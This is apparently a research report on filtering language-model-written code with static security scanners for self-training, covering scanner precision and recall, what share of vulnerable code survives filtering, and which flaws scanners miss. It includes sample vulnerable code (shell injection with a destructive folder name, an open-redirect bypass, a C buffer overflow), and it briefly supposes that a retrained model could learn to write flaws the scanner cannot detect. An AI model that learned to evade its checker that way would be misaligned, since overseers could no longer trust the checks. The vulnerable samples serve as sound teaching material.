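The gap between this kappa and the 0.94 in the hand-labelled study probably comes more from differences in what the reviewers were asked than from differences between the reviewers. It is much easier to decide whether a program contains one named weakness than whether it contains anything exploitable.

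### Why recall ranges from about 4% to 94%

A scanner that raises more alerts will usually have higher recall, even if it chooses programs at random. To separate how often a scanner fires from how well it chooses, write t for the share of all programs that are both vulnerable and flagged, b for the base rate and f for the share flagged. Precision is t/f and recall is t/b, so

precision / b = recall / f

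Both sides equal t/(b · f). This ratio is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable divided by the share of all programs that are vulnerable, so it is 1 for a scanner that flags at random. In the hand-labelled study it is 1.7 for CodeQL and 1.3 for Semgrep. In the results from Lunghi and colleagues it is about 1.05 on RiskyPy with every model, and between 0.94 and 1.21 elsewhere. Recall varies more than twentyfold across their benchmarks while the ratio changes little, so most of the variation in recall comes from how often the scanners flag programs. The ratios are low partly because the base rates are high; at a base rate of 87%, even a perfect scanner could reach only 1.15.

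How often scanners fire depends heavily on how the tasks were chosen. A task entered RiskyPy only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution, which almost guarantees high recall. Lunghi and colleagues picked SecEvalPlus because scanners rarely raise alerts on its solutions. They meant their benchmarks to cover the extremes, and a developer's own tasks will probably fall somewhere between. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that the tasks in common functionality benchmarks are so simple that nearly all the solutions come out as secure. Recall means little on those benchmarks because there are hardly any vulnerable programs to find.

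The results depend on the scanner's rules as much as on the tasks. In the guidance experiments that Lunghi and colleagues ran on the same benchmarks, only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted a model, so a single rule can shift the results for a whole benchmark. On BaxBench, the most common alert was about the required server address. An application flagged for its address counts toward recall if an exploit succeeds against it for an unrelated reason, so much of the 32.4% recall is probably coincidence.

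CodeQL has different rules and a more thorough analysis, but it still did poorly on one set of short programs. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced REAL, a method that rewards a model for code that passes both unit tests and a program analyzer. They found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on SecCodePLT+, their extended version of a benchmark of security-sensitive coding tasks, and built their own detector instead. They give no figures for CodeQL's performance, so this is weaker evidence than either of the measurements above.

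This is consistent with CodeQL probably not flagging `find_user`, since the reference solutions in SecCodePLT+ average 128 tokens, about the length of a short function. The REAL detector also uses taint analysis, but it errs on the side of raising an alert because Yao and colleagues wanted to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible. They describe CodeQL, Bandit and similar tools as designed mainly for precision. A detector like theirs should have higher recall on short functions, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

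Dai and colleagues compared CodeQL with two other static analyzers and two language models. They report that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in model-written code, because its rules don't cover the whole CWE catalogue and the rules for a given weakness may not cover every form of it.

Dai and colleagues' main example also shows that whether a scanner is right depends on what counts as insecure. The task is to write a function that runs a backup script provided by the user and logs when it started and ended. The model's solution passes the script's name to the `bash` command interpreter. CodeQL raises no alert, even with GitHub's extended rules, and Dai and colleagues count this as a missed command injection because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the function is supposed to run whatever script it receives. A reviewer who assumed that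 only administrators could call it might label the program secure, in which case CodeQL would be right not to raise an alert.

Scanners can also apply the stricter standard. In one rule that Liu and colleagues supplied to PurpCode, the example of bad code runs the directory-listing command `ls` through a shell. The command is a fixed string, so an attacker cannot alter it. A reviewer who asks whether code follows good practice would count an alert on that line as correct, while an exploit-based test would count it as a false alarm. Much of the disagreement over precision reflects this difference in standards. Lunghi and colleagues, whose judges looked for exploitable flaws or failed security tests, generally found alerts less informative than Firouzi and Ghafari did, whose reviewers looked for a named weakness that the scanners often have rules for.

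### C and C++

Many of the serious flaws in C and C++ programs are memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. The evidence on scanners is less direct for these languages than for Python.

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected 7,223 C++ solutions to competitive-programming problems from three open-weight models, along with 1,695 human solutions to the same problems. They ran two static analyzers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, and compared the results with those of sanitizers, which add checks at compile time that report memory errors and arithmetic overflows as the program runs. Sanitizers seldom raise false alarms, but they can find only errors that the test inputs trigger.

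Groups of programs with more alerts did not always have more sanitizer errors. Clang-tidy flagged 59% of the human programs and about 30% of the model-written ones, while the sanitizers found errors in 2.6% of the human programs that compiled and 9.3% of the model-written ones. Among the three models, Google's Gemma had the highest share of programs flagged by cppcheck, at 45.6%, and the lowest share with sanitizer errors, at 8.6%. Most cppcheck alerts concerned code quality, partly because the researchers had turned on its style checks. Length predicted alerts much better than authorship did. A one-standard-deviation increase in a program's length multiplied the odds of a cppcheck alert by about six.

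These comparisons are between whole groups of programs, so they can't be used to calculate recall or precision. A stricter choice of rules might also have done better. The study does show how much the base rate can vary. The sanitizers found errors in only 14 (1.8%) of the 764 model-written programs that passed all their tests. A scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate as Semgrep had in the hand-labelled study would have a precision of about 3% on such programs, compared with 52% on the Python set. A precision figure therefore can't be applied to a different set of tasks without adjusting for the base rate.

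Scanners did far worse in *Broken by Default* (2026). Blain and Noiseux had five models write 250 programs in C and Python and analyzed them with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In 90 programs, Z3 found a value that would trigger a fault, typically an integer overflow in calculating how much memory to reserve. CodeQL flagged none of the 90. Together, CodeQL, Semgrep, Bandit and three analyzers for C flagged two, both because of an unsafe string function elsewhere in the code.

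The comparison probably overstates how badly scanners do. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose product, COBALT, supplied the list of flaws, so it includes only flaws that their product can find. Their method also lets the number of items take any 32-bit value, which shows that the calculation could overflow, but not that an attacker could supply the value. On a 64-bit machine, C normally does the multiplication in their main example in 64 bits, where the value they cite would not overflow. They did confirm six of seven selected flaws by running them, though these included a SQL injection and a weak password hash as well as memory errors. The safest conclusion is that the six tools miss nearly all flaws of this type, which is little evidence about their recall on other types.

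### When alerts are more reliable

Scanners did better in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), where a human expert checked CodeQL and Semgrep alerts in a random sample of model-written projects and found that 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's were correct. Whole projects show where data comes from, which should help CodeQL in particular. The expert also judged each alert by the definition of the weakness it named, so an alert about an unexpected weakness could count as correct. The audit covered only code that the scanners had flagged, so it can't measure recall, and without a base rate nobody can tell how much better than chance the precision is.

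In the hand-labelled study, requiring both CodeQL and Semgrep to flag a program raised precision to 76% and lowered the false-positive rate to 6%. Recall was only four percentage points lower than with CodeQL alone. Rejecting a program when either scanner flags it would raise recall to 58% (CodeQL's 34% plus Semgrep's 54%, minus the 30% caught by both) and the false-positive rate to about 37%. Compared with Semgrep alone, this would catch only another 4% of the vulnerable programs and reject about another 5% of the secure ones.

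Agreement between scanners is weaker evidence when they share rules, as Bandit and Semgrep do for the most common Python patterns. Commercial tools can share rules with other scanners too. For example, Liu and colleagues' training prompts include an alert about running a command through a shell, which links to Bandit's documentation for its rule against that practice. If Bandit also flags the same line, the second alert adds almost no evidence.

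Some rules appear to be much more reliable than average. When Lunghi and colleagues used Semgrep to guide DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the rule against `pickle` interrupted the model on 12 programs. In all 12 cases, the program the model had written for the same task without guidance was insecure. For the rule against `eval`, which runs text as code, this was true in at least 27 of 33 cases. Both shares are well above the model's base rate of insecure programs on any of the three benchmarks. The counts are small and cover three runs of the same tasks, and a program can be insecure for a reason other than the one in the alert. Still, a developer might be able to improve a gate's precision by labelling a sample of alerts for each rule and dropping the rules that are usually wrong. The sample would have to come from the tasks in the training set, because a rule's reliability depends on the task, as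 the alert about BaxBench's server address shows.

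## What share of vulnerable code is left after filtering

Recall and precision describe a scanner's mistakes, but a developer who trains on the programs that pass the scanner also needs to know what share of them are vulnerable. Neither Firouzi and Ghafari nor Lunghi and colleagues report that share, so every figure below for the code left after filtering is a calculation from the rates they published.

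### The formula

As before, b is the base rate, R the recall, P the precision and f the share of programs flagged. Vulnerable programs that the scanner misses make up b · (1 − R) of the total, and all unflagged programs make up 1 − f. The vulnerable share among the programs kept is therefore

b′ = b · (1 − R) / (1 − f)

Where a paper gives precision but not f, f = b · R / P.

The gate lowers the vulnerable share only if recall (R) exceeds the share of programs flagged (f). Since R/f equals P/b, this means precision (P) must exceed the base rate (b). For example, a scanner with 60% precision raises the vulnerable share if 65% of the programs were vulnerable before filtering.

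The imaginary scanner in the `find_user` example had a precision of 87.5%, above the base rate of 78%, so the gate lowers the share of vulnerable code. Of the 50 programs it keeps, 35 (70%) are vulnerable.

### The hand-labelled programs

Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers found 39% of GPT-4o's programs vulnerable. For every 1,000 such programs, the gate would have these effects:

| Programs dropped | Vulnerable dropped | Secure dropped | Kept | Vulnerable share of kept |
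|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 39% |
| Flagged by CodeQL | 133 | 65 | 802 | 32% |
| Flagged by Semgrep | 211 | 194 | 595 | 30% |
| Flagged by either | 226 | 223 | 551 | 30% |
| Flagged by both | 117 | 37 | 846 | 32% |

Filtering with CodeQL removes about 20% of the programs and leaves 32% of the rest vulnerable. Semgrep removes about 40% but lowers the vulnerable share by only two more percentage points. Removing every program that either scanner flags discards 45% of them and still leaves about 30% of the rest vulnerable. Removing only the programs that both scanners flag works about as well as CodeQL alone and discards far fewer secure programs, so it is probably the best tradeoff of the four.

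The share of vulnerable code left after filtering depends mostly on how many vulnerable programs the scanner misses. False alarms mainly reduce the number of training examples. If CodeQL had raised no false alarms but caught the same vulnerable programs, the share would be 30% instead of 32%. A scanner without false alarms would need a recall of 83% to bring the share down to 10%, and CodeQL's recall was 34%.

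When vulnerable code is rarer, the gate discards more secure programs for each vulnerable one it removes. It multiplies the ratio of vulnerable to secure programs by (1 − R) / (1 − false-positive rate), a factor of 0.74 for CodeQL here and 0.68 for Semgrep. Among the C++ programs described earlier that passed all their tests, sanitizers found errors in 1.8%. If Semgrep's error rates also held for those programs, the gate would lower that share to 1.2% and discard about a third of the programs, nearly all of them secure.

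The percentages for the hand-labelled set are probably too low, since the reviewers checked each program for only one weakness. The set also includes every program that GPT-4o wrote for the 108 tasks, whether or not it worked, so a pipeline that runs unit tests first would start from a somewhat different mix of programs.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues scanned only working programs, as a scanner gate would. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, dropping everything that Semgrep or Bandit flagged gives these results:

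| Benchmark | Working programs | Vulnerable before | Kept | Vulnerable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 335 | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 109 | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 22 | 27.3% |

Filtering with the scanner has almost no effect on SecEvalPlus. On BaxBench, it discards a third of the working applications and slightly raises the exploitable share of those left, because 38.6% of the discarded applications are exploitable, a lower rate than among all the working applications.

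Of the three, only RiskyPy has a clear fall in the share of vulnerable programs. The gate keeps about a tenth of the RiskyPy programs, and six of the 22 it keeps are vulnerable. With so few programs, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%, and the true range is wider because the programs come from three runs of the same tasks.

Filtering a training set that mixes such tasks can give a worse result than filtering any of its parts alone. From 1,000 working programs of each kind, the gate would keep 965 from SecEvalPlus, 657 from BaxBench and 104 from RiskyPy, and the vulnerable share of the whole set would rise from 49% to 52%. Most of the programs the gate removes come from RiskyPy, so the remaining set consists mainly of SecEvalPlus programs, which are vulnerable more often and in ways the scanners rarely detect. The size of the rise means little because the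 three benchmarks judge security differently, but a real training set could shift in the same way.

### Which tasks lose their samples

In that mixture, RiskyPy's share of the programs falls from a third to 6%. RiskyPy is the benchmark whose tasks involve parsing XML, running shell commands, loading pickled data or fetching web addresses. Lunghi and colleagues had Semgrep interrupt DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as it wrote programs for all three benchmarks. The rule about XML parsers stopped the model on 99 programs, the rule about computed web addresses on 73, and the rule about shell commands on 45.

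How much filtering harms the training data for a task depends on whether the rule flags one way of doing the task or the task itself. A program can satisfy the XML rule by using `defusedxml`, a hardened version of Python's standard parser, so the model can still learn from programs that parse XML. Similarly, for database tasks, a Semgrep gate would drop the version of `find_user` that joins strings and keep the one that uses a placeholder. If the model usually joins strings, the gate would drop most of the task's samples, but the few that remain would be good examples.

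The rule about web addresses flags any request to an address computed at runtime. Many RiskyPy tasks require such a request, so no rewrite can both do the task and comply with the rule. Filtering either removes these tasks almost entirely from the training set or keeps only programs that make the request in a form Semgrep doesn't recognize.

Either way, the model trains on fewer examples of security-sensitive work, and a larger share of its training goes to tasks where security hardly comes up. A developer who checks only the final training set's alert count would see this as an improvement.

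### Drawing again

The developer could prevent the skew by setting a quota for each task and generating programs until enough of them pass both gates. If alerts were random, each accepted program would take 1/(1 − f) working attempts on average, or about 1.5 on BaxBench and almost 10 on RiskyPy.

Drawing again restores the number of samples, but the vulnerable share among accepted programs for any one task stays at b′, because each new program comes from the same model and faces the same scanner. That share can be very high on the tasks that need the most attempts. With a scanner that has 90% recall and no false alarms, a task where half of the model's programs are vulnerable takes an average of 1.8 attempts per accepted program, and 9% of accepted programs are vulnerable. On a task where 98% are vulnerable, it takes an average of 8.5 attempts, and 83% of accepted programs are vulnerable.

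The same problem occurs with other imperfect checks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derived an equivalent formula for answers to mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked the accepted answers, and false passes were more common on problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs checked by unit tests. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and a pass on the hard tasks that remain is more likely to be false. If false passes do harm, further attempts soon do more harm than good. Weaker models are worse off because their wrong programs pass more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this link between accuracy and false passes on three code benchmarks.

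*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that alerts don't occur at random either. Its method rewrites a model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task, until Semgrep flags less of its code. In a side experiment, Einstein and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT models write code for tasks that tend to trigger alerts, gave each model the line number of any alert, and asked again until Semgrep raised none or the model had used 36 retries. A few retries with the rewritten prompt left fewer tasks with an alert than 30 retries with any of the ordinary prompts, including one that told the model to write secure code.

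If the attempts had been independent, 30 retries would have cleared practically every task. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, reports that 22.1% of test-passing programs from GPT-5.4 Nano and 15.8% from GPT-5.4 were flagged when the prompt asked for secure code. At 22.1%, five independent attempts would leave an alert on about one task in 1,900. The ordinary prompts still trailed after 30 retries, so some tasks must draw an alert nearly every time, even when the model is told which line is at fault. A developer should therefore expect most tasks to need one to three attempts, and a minority to keep drawing alerts after any practical number. Semgrep supplied both the feedback and the score, so the experiment measures how many attempts it takes to stop the alerts, and the code could still be vulnerable.

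### Repairing instead

Repair can keep tasks that redrawing would lose, but it can also break good programs. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when replacing flagged answers pays, for a model answering mathematics questions. Carried over to code, let s be the share of flagged vulnerable programs that the repair makes secure, and d the share of flagged secure programs that it breaks or makes vulnerable. Replacing every flagged program with its repair increases the number of good programs only if

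P · s > (1 − P) · d

At Semgrep's 52% precision on the hand-labelled set, s has to be at least 0.92 times d. At the 38.6% precision measured for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, s has to be at least 1.6 times d.

Testing and scanning the repairs again removes the broken ones, so those that remain are more likely to be sound. Lunghi and colleagues' results for RiskyPy can be used to compare dropping flagged programs with two ways of acting on the alert, FDSP and steering. FDSP is the repair loop described earlier, run here with Semgrep. Steering interrupts the model at the first alert, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the alert to the prompt before the model continues. In the table, a program counts as accepted if it worked and neither scanner flagged it.

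| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy | Attempts that end in an accepted program | Vulnerable share of accepted | Tokens per accepted program (one plain program = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10% | 27% | 10 |
| Steering | 57% | at most 31% | 3 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 58% | at most 17% | 15 |

The upper limits come from the published totals. With FDSP, 71.7% of attempts gave a working program and 61.6% gave one that was working and secure, so 10.1% were working and insecure. Even if neither scanner flagged any of those, they would make up only 17% of the accepted programs. For this model, repairing flagged programs yields almost six times as many training examples as dropping them, and a smaller share of those examples is probably vulnerable.

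A weaker model gains much less. For Qwen2.5-72B, the same loop raises the share of attempts accepted from 19% to 49%, but between 38% and 52% of the accepted programs are vulnerable, compared with 48% when flagged programs are dropped. Lunghi and colleagues found that the Qwen models often broke a program when a fix required restructuring it. On the rule against `eval`, steering fixed 3% of Qwen2.5-72B's cases and broke 37%, while it fixed 64% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's and broke none. In self-training, a model writes its own repairs, so weaker models, which most need better examples, are the least able to produce them.

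Long repair loops may also introduce new vulnerabilities. Shukla (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had a language model "improve" code repeatedly, under four styles of prompt, and counted 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five iterations. A repair gate would reject only the ones its scanner detects.

### Several rounds with the same scanner

Under the simplest assumption, the retrained model writes only the programs that were kept, each as often as it appears in the filtered set. In that case, only the first round of self-training lowers the vulnerable share. The scanner gives the same program the same result every time, so it accepts everything the new model writes, and the vulnerable share stays at b′ in later rounds.

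The formula from Song and colleagues leads to the same result. In their analysis, repeated filtering concentrates the model on whatever the filter is most likely to accept, and the model stops changing once the filter is equally likely to accept everything it writes. Later rounds therefore don't favour a secure program over one with a flaw that the scanner misses, just as a test gate doesn't favour either version of `find_user`.

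Filtering also makes the flaws that the scanner misses more common. Removing the flagged programs multiplies the share of each remaining kind of program, secure or vulnerable, by 1/(1 − f). On the hand-labelled set, vulnerable programs that Semgrep misses make up 18% of what GPT-4o wrote and 30% of what a perfect imitator would write. On RiskyPy, with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, their share rises from 3% to 27%. The total share of vulnerable programs still falls in both cases because the flagged flaws disappear, but every vulnerability the new model writes is one that the scanner misses.

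### When the model doesn't copy exactly

Real fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way toward its training data. Suppose each round moves it halfway, so that half of its programs resemble its previous output and half resemble the filtered set. The flagged share then halves every round. With Semgrep and the hand-labelled programs, the vulnerable share falls from 39% to 35%, 32% and then 31% over three rounds, approaching 30%. Exact imitation reaches 30% in one round, so later rounds help only when the model learns more slowly.

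Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove something similar for linear regression, a much simpler model. Retraining on outputs that an outside checker has approved can improve the model at first, but in the long run the model converges on the answer built into the checker. Unless the checker is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse. They saw the same pattern in small experiments with handwritten digits and news summaries. None of this involved code, and a scanner's blind spots only loosely resemble the checker bias they studied.

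A cleaner training set doesn't guarantee a better model. Song and colleagues tested a gate that accepted only programs that compiled. In the fifth round with the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 89.8% of the accepted programs ran, compared with 33.4% without a filter. But the model's score on a standard set of programming problems had fallen from 37.2% to 9.8%. Without the gate it fell to 4.3%, so the gate helped, but far less than the improvement in the training data would suggest. A gate that requires programs to pass tests may prevent most of this loss. But if later rounds remove few more flaws and can still erode the model's skill, a developer has little reason to run many of them with the same scanner.

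The largest uncertainty is whether training on code the scanner approves changes the rate at which the model writes flaws the scanner misses. The calculations above assume that these flaws keep their proportion to the secure programs, but a model learns habits that extend beyond the programs it has seen. A model that sees many queries with placeholders might become more careful with outside input, even where no scanner rule applies. It might also learn to write flaws in forms that the scanner doesn't detect.

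Fairly modest changes in how common unflagged flaws are would matter. With Semgrep on the hand-labelled programs, the gate's benefit would disappear if these flaws became 29% more common than the calculation predicts. If they became 35% less common than predicted, the gate would halve the original vulnerable share. The scanner's error rates don't indicate which change is more likely, so finding out would require training experiments with an independent oracle.

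## Which kinds of vulnerability scanners miss

Scanners miss some kinds of flaws in a model's code more often than others, so filtering the training set with a scanner leaves in the kinds that are harder to detect. A scanner can find some flaws from a single line of code. For others it has to follow data through the program, and some depend on facts that the source code doesn't contain, such as who is allowed to see a record.

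### Dangerous calls

Some Python calls are risky almost anywhere, so a rule only has to recognize them:

```python
def restore_session(blob):
    return pickle.loads(blob)

def list_folder(path):
    return subprocess.run("ls " + path, shell=True, capture_output=True)
```

`pickle.loads` runs any code an attacker has hidden in the data. With `shell=True`, the whole string goes to a command interpreter, so a folder name of `.; rm -rf ~` would delete the user's files. Bandit would flag both functions, under rules B301 and B602. Semgrep has similar rules, and both scanners also flag `eval` and unsafe XML parsers. CodeQL would probably flag neither function by itself, because nothing shows where the argument comes from. It passes `find_user` for the same reason.

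When scanners flag model-written code, they usually identify the right weakness. In *SecDrift* (2026), which compares the security of such code across industry sectors, Bandit flagged 515 programs and Semgrep flagged 363 of them. For 514 of the 515, the alert matched the weakness that the task targeted. But all the alerts fell into three categories of weakness. In the other categories, either the models wrote no flaws or the rules missed them, and alert counts can't show which.

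Recognizing a call is not enough when its safety depends on its purpose:

```python
def hash_password(password):
    return hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()

def session_cookie():
    return random.randbytes(32).hex()
```

Scanners can miss vulnerabilities that depend on what a function is used for. SHA-256 is good for checking that a file is intact but unsuitable for storing passwords, because it is so fast that an attacker with stolen hashes can try enormous numbers of guesses. Python's `random` module is fine for a game but not for a login cookie, because someone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. A rule that flagged every use of either would mostly raise false alarms. Bandit gives its rule on `random` low severity, so a filter that rejects only findings of medium severity or higher would accept `session_cookie`.

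Language models can also misjudge whether a random value is secure. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote rules for an open-source scanner and a second reviewed the alerts. The reviewing model first dismissed an alert on `random.randbytes(32)` in a login cookie because 32 bytes seemed long enough, but reversed its verdict after the rule-writing model pointed out that the generator was predictable.

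### Input that reaches a dangerous call

Injection flaws require the scanner to connect a source of untrusted input with a dangerous operation. Melo and colleagues show an example from the OWASP Benchmark for Python, a synthetic suite of 1,230 test files labelled vulnerable or safe. In condensed form, it works roughly like this:

```python
param = request.form.get("user")
conf.set("login", "keyB", param)
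bar = conf.get("login", "keyB")
cur.execute(f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE password='{bar}'")
```

Bandit would flag the last line because it builds SQL from a string. CodeQL has to recognize `request.form` as a source and `execute` as a sink, and it also needs a rule that the configuration object between them returns from `get` what `set` stored. Without that rule, CodeQL stops tracking the input at the second line. A crude rule that treats everything in the object as untrusted would cause a false alarm on a program that stores the input under `keyB` and reads a fixed value from `keyA`.

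Scanners did poorly on this benchmark with their standard rules, even though its files contain web requests for CodeQL to start from. Melo and colleagues scored each tool by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Bandit scored 0.37, CodeQL 0.30 and Semgrep 0.19, whereas flagging every file would have scored 0.54. If F is the F1 score and P the precision, recall is

R = F · P / (2P − F)

Flagging files at random would have a precision of 37%, since 452 of the 1,230 files are vulnerable. If CodeQL's alerts were at least that precise, its recall was between 18% and 25%. Bandit's recall was between 23% and 37%, although it traces no data. So even when the source and the sink are both visible in the code, a scanner often misses the flow because it lacks a correct description of a step between them.

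### An open redirect that passed both scanners

An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to whatever address a link contains. Attackers use it to disguise a link to their own site as a link to a trusted one. Firouzi and Ghafari describe an example that GPT-4o frequently offered as secure. A regular expression restricted redirects to example.com, but the code never checked the hostname that Python's address parser returned. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep raised an alert. A function with the same flaw could look like this:

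```python
ALLOWED = re.compile(r"^https://example\.com")

@app.route("/go")
def go():
    url = request.args.get("url", "")
    parsed = urlparse(url)
    if parsed.scheme == "https" and ALLOWED.match(url):
        return redirect(url)
    return "Invalid address", 400
```

Suppose an attacker sends out a link to `https://example.com@evil.com`. The regular expression matches because the address starts with `https://example.com`. But the browser treats the text between `//` and `@` as a username and goes to evil.com. The parser correctly sets `parsed.hostname` to `evil.com`, but the function uses only `parsed.scheme`. Firouzi and Ghafari add that percent-encoded variants, which replace characters with numeric codes, may also get through. A stricter function would require `parsed.netloc`, which includes any username, to equal `example.com`.

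A rule that looks for redirects without any check would miss a program that checks the redirect address with a faulty regular expression. Taint analysis would either still treat the address as untrusted after the check, and flag every program that validates addresses properly with a regular expression, or treat it as safe and miss the flaw. To tell faulty checks from sound ones, the scanner would have to work out which addresses the expression accepts and how a browser would read them.

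Someone could write a rule for this mistake, such as one that flags expressions matching a domain without requiring a slash after it. GPT-4o found and fixed the remaining weaknesses once the prompt mentioned open redirects or percent-encoding, so the attack is well known.

### Missing checks and business logic

Some flaws consist of a line that nobody wrote:

```python
@app.route("/invoices/<int:number>")
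@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return jsonify(db.get_invoice(number))
```

Lunghi and colleagues say that pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorization checks or business-logic flaws. For example, a web application might let any logged-in customer read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the address. The same code would be secure if the records were notices meant for all members, so Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL would probably all accept it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* used GPT-4o alongside CodeQL because some weaknesses are difficult to detect by static analysis. The prompt asked about missing authentication, unrestricted file uploads and poorly protected credentials, among others.

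Whether code has a business-logic error also depends on what the program is meant to do. A shop that multiplies price by quantity will owe money to a customer who orders −3 items. In a program that records returns, the negative total would be correct.

Scanners can find configuration flaws when the setting is in the code. For example, Bandit flags a Flask web application that starts with `debug=True`, a setting that can let visitors run code on the server. It can't detect the same setting in an environment variable or a deployment file. Some settings are only wrong in certain deployments, like the server address that Semgrep flagged on BaxBench even though the tasks required it.

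### Race conditions and resource exhaustion

Other flaws depend on what else is happening while the program runs:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if account.balance >= amount:
        account.balance -= amount
        account.save()
        pay_out(amount)
```

If the account holds 100 and two requests each withdraw 100 at the same moment, both can pass the balance check before either saves the new balance, and the bank pays out 200. The function is safe if its caller locks the account first. All three scanners would probably miss this error, because each line is ordinary and the problem is in the timing.

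Scanners can also miss resource exhaustion. A function that reserves four bytes of memory per pixel works for ordinary images, but an image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels would take 40 gigabytes. This is a vulnerability if an untrusted user can choose the dimensions and nothing else limits them.

A flaw's CWE number doesn't always indicate whether a scanner can find it. CWE-400 covers uncontrolled resource consumption, including the kind caused by an oversized image. According to a training prompt that Liu and colleagues reproduce, CodeGuru also applies CWE-400 to files that a program may fail to close. It finds those by looking for paths through the code that never close the file, which requires no knowledge of the server or its users. A single detection rate for CWE-400 would average the results for two very different problems.

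### What a function hides outside its project

A scanner that checks a single function has to judge it without the project it would belong to. The function below inserts a visitor's comment into a web page with Jinja2, a template library:

```python
def show_comment(env, comment):
    return env.from_string("<p>{{ c }}</p>").render(c=comment)
```

It is unclear from this function alone whether `comment` comes from an outsider, whether a caller has already cleaned it, or whether `env`, which holds the template settings, converts HTML tags into harmless text. If `env` doesn't, a script in an uncleaned comment will run in every reader's browser. Bandit has a rule that flags the creation of a Jinja2 environment with this protection off, but the line that creates `env` is elsewhere in the project, so the rule has nothing to match in the isolated function.

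The missing context can contain protections as well as flaws. If a web framework checks permissions before it calls any function, a function without its own check is safe. A human reviewer seeing only the function would have the same difficulty as the scanner in telling whether it is safe.

In self-training, a function can pass the scanner and enter the training set because no other code calls it. The retrained model may later write the same function inside a web application, where its argument comes from an attacker. Passing the isolated function was reasonable, but training on it taught the model a pattern that is unsafe in other contexts.

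### Exploits in files without alerts

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for exploitable flaws in code that scanners had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and 654 files produced no alerts of any severity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano examined each of those 654 files five times. If it reported the same weakness in at least three runs, it wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated container. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts demonstrated it.

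This process confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files without alerts. The table lists eight of the most frequently confirmed types, which account for 90 of the 120.

| Weakness | Confirmed in files without alerts | Alerts with this CWE number elsewhere in the collection | What a scanner would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption | 27 | Yes | Limits at runtime |
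| CWE-338, predictable random-number generator | 15 | None | Purpose of the number |
| CWE-330, insufficiently random values | 14 | Yes | Purpose of the number |
| CWE-916, password hash too easy to compute | 9 | None | That the input is a password |
| CWE-22, path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) | 7 | Yes | Source of the file path |
| CWE-73, outside control of a file name | 6 | None | Source of the file name |
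| CWE-770, allocation without limits | 6 | None | Limits at runtime |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 6 | None | Who may do what |

These counts include only flaws that the scanners missed, so they don't give detection rates. Calculating a detection rate for path traversal, for example, would also require the number of path-traversal flaws in the 701 files that the scanners flagged. The counts fit the classification above because most of the confirmed flaws depend on purpose, permissions or conditions at runtime. The model also reported possible code injection in some files, but its attacks didn't confirm any, possibly because the scanners had already removed most files with an obvious `eval`.

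The total of 12.7% is probably too low for these files, because Pourleyli and colleagues attacked only the suspected weaknesses that the model identified. Some individual counts may be too high, because the same model found the flaws and judged the attacks, and could repeat its own mistakes. The containers also had only 256 megabytes of memory, which makes memory exhaustion easier to demonstrate than on a real server. The attacks confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak randomness but only 7 of 35 for path traversal, probably because it is much easier to show that a generator is predictable than to reach a forbidden file.

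The mix of weaknesses also reflects the datasets. One dataset, RedCode, tests how coding agents handle risky tasks and supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed cases. Code from ordinary programming tasks could have a different mix.

An absent CWE number doesn't prove that a scanner has no relevant rule. CWE-338, for example, is a narrower form of CWE-330, for which Bandit did raise alerts. A scanner can also miss cases of a weakness that its rules are counted as covering. *SecDrift* counts Bandit's rule *B108* toward path traversal, but that rule looks for hard-coded temporary folders, so it would miss a function that opens any file a visitor names.

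### Memory errors in C and C++

C and C++ leave the programmer to manage memory, which allows errors that ordinary Python code can't contain:

```c
char *copy_name(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char *buf = malloc(64);
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    return buf;
}
```

The function copies `n` bytes into its 64-byte buffer, so it writes past the end whenever `n` is larger than 64. A pattern rule can catch `gets`, which never checks the length of its input, but a rule that flagged every `memcpy` would also flag many correct programs. The scanner has to compare `n` with the size of the buffer, and only the callers determine `n`. Bandit doesn't read C. Semgrep and CodeQL do, but without a caller they would probably not flag this function.

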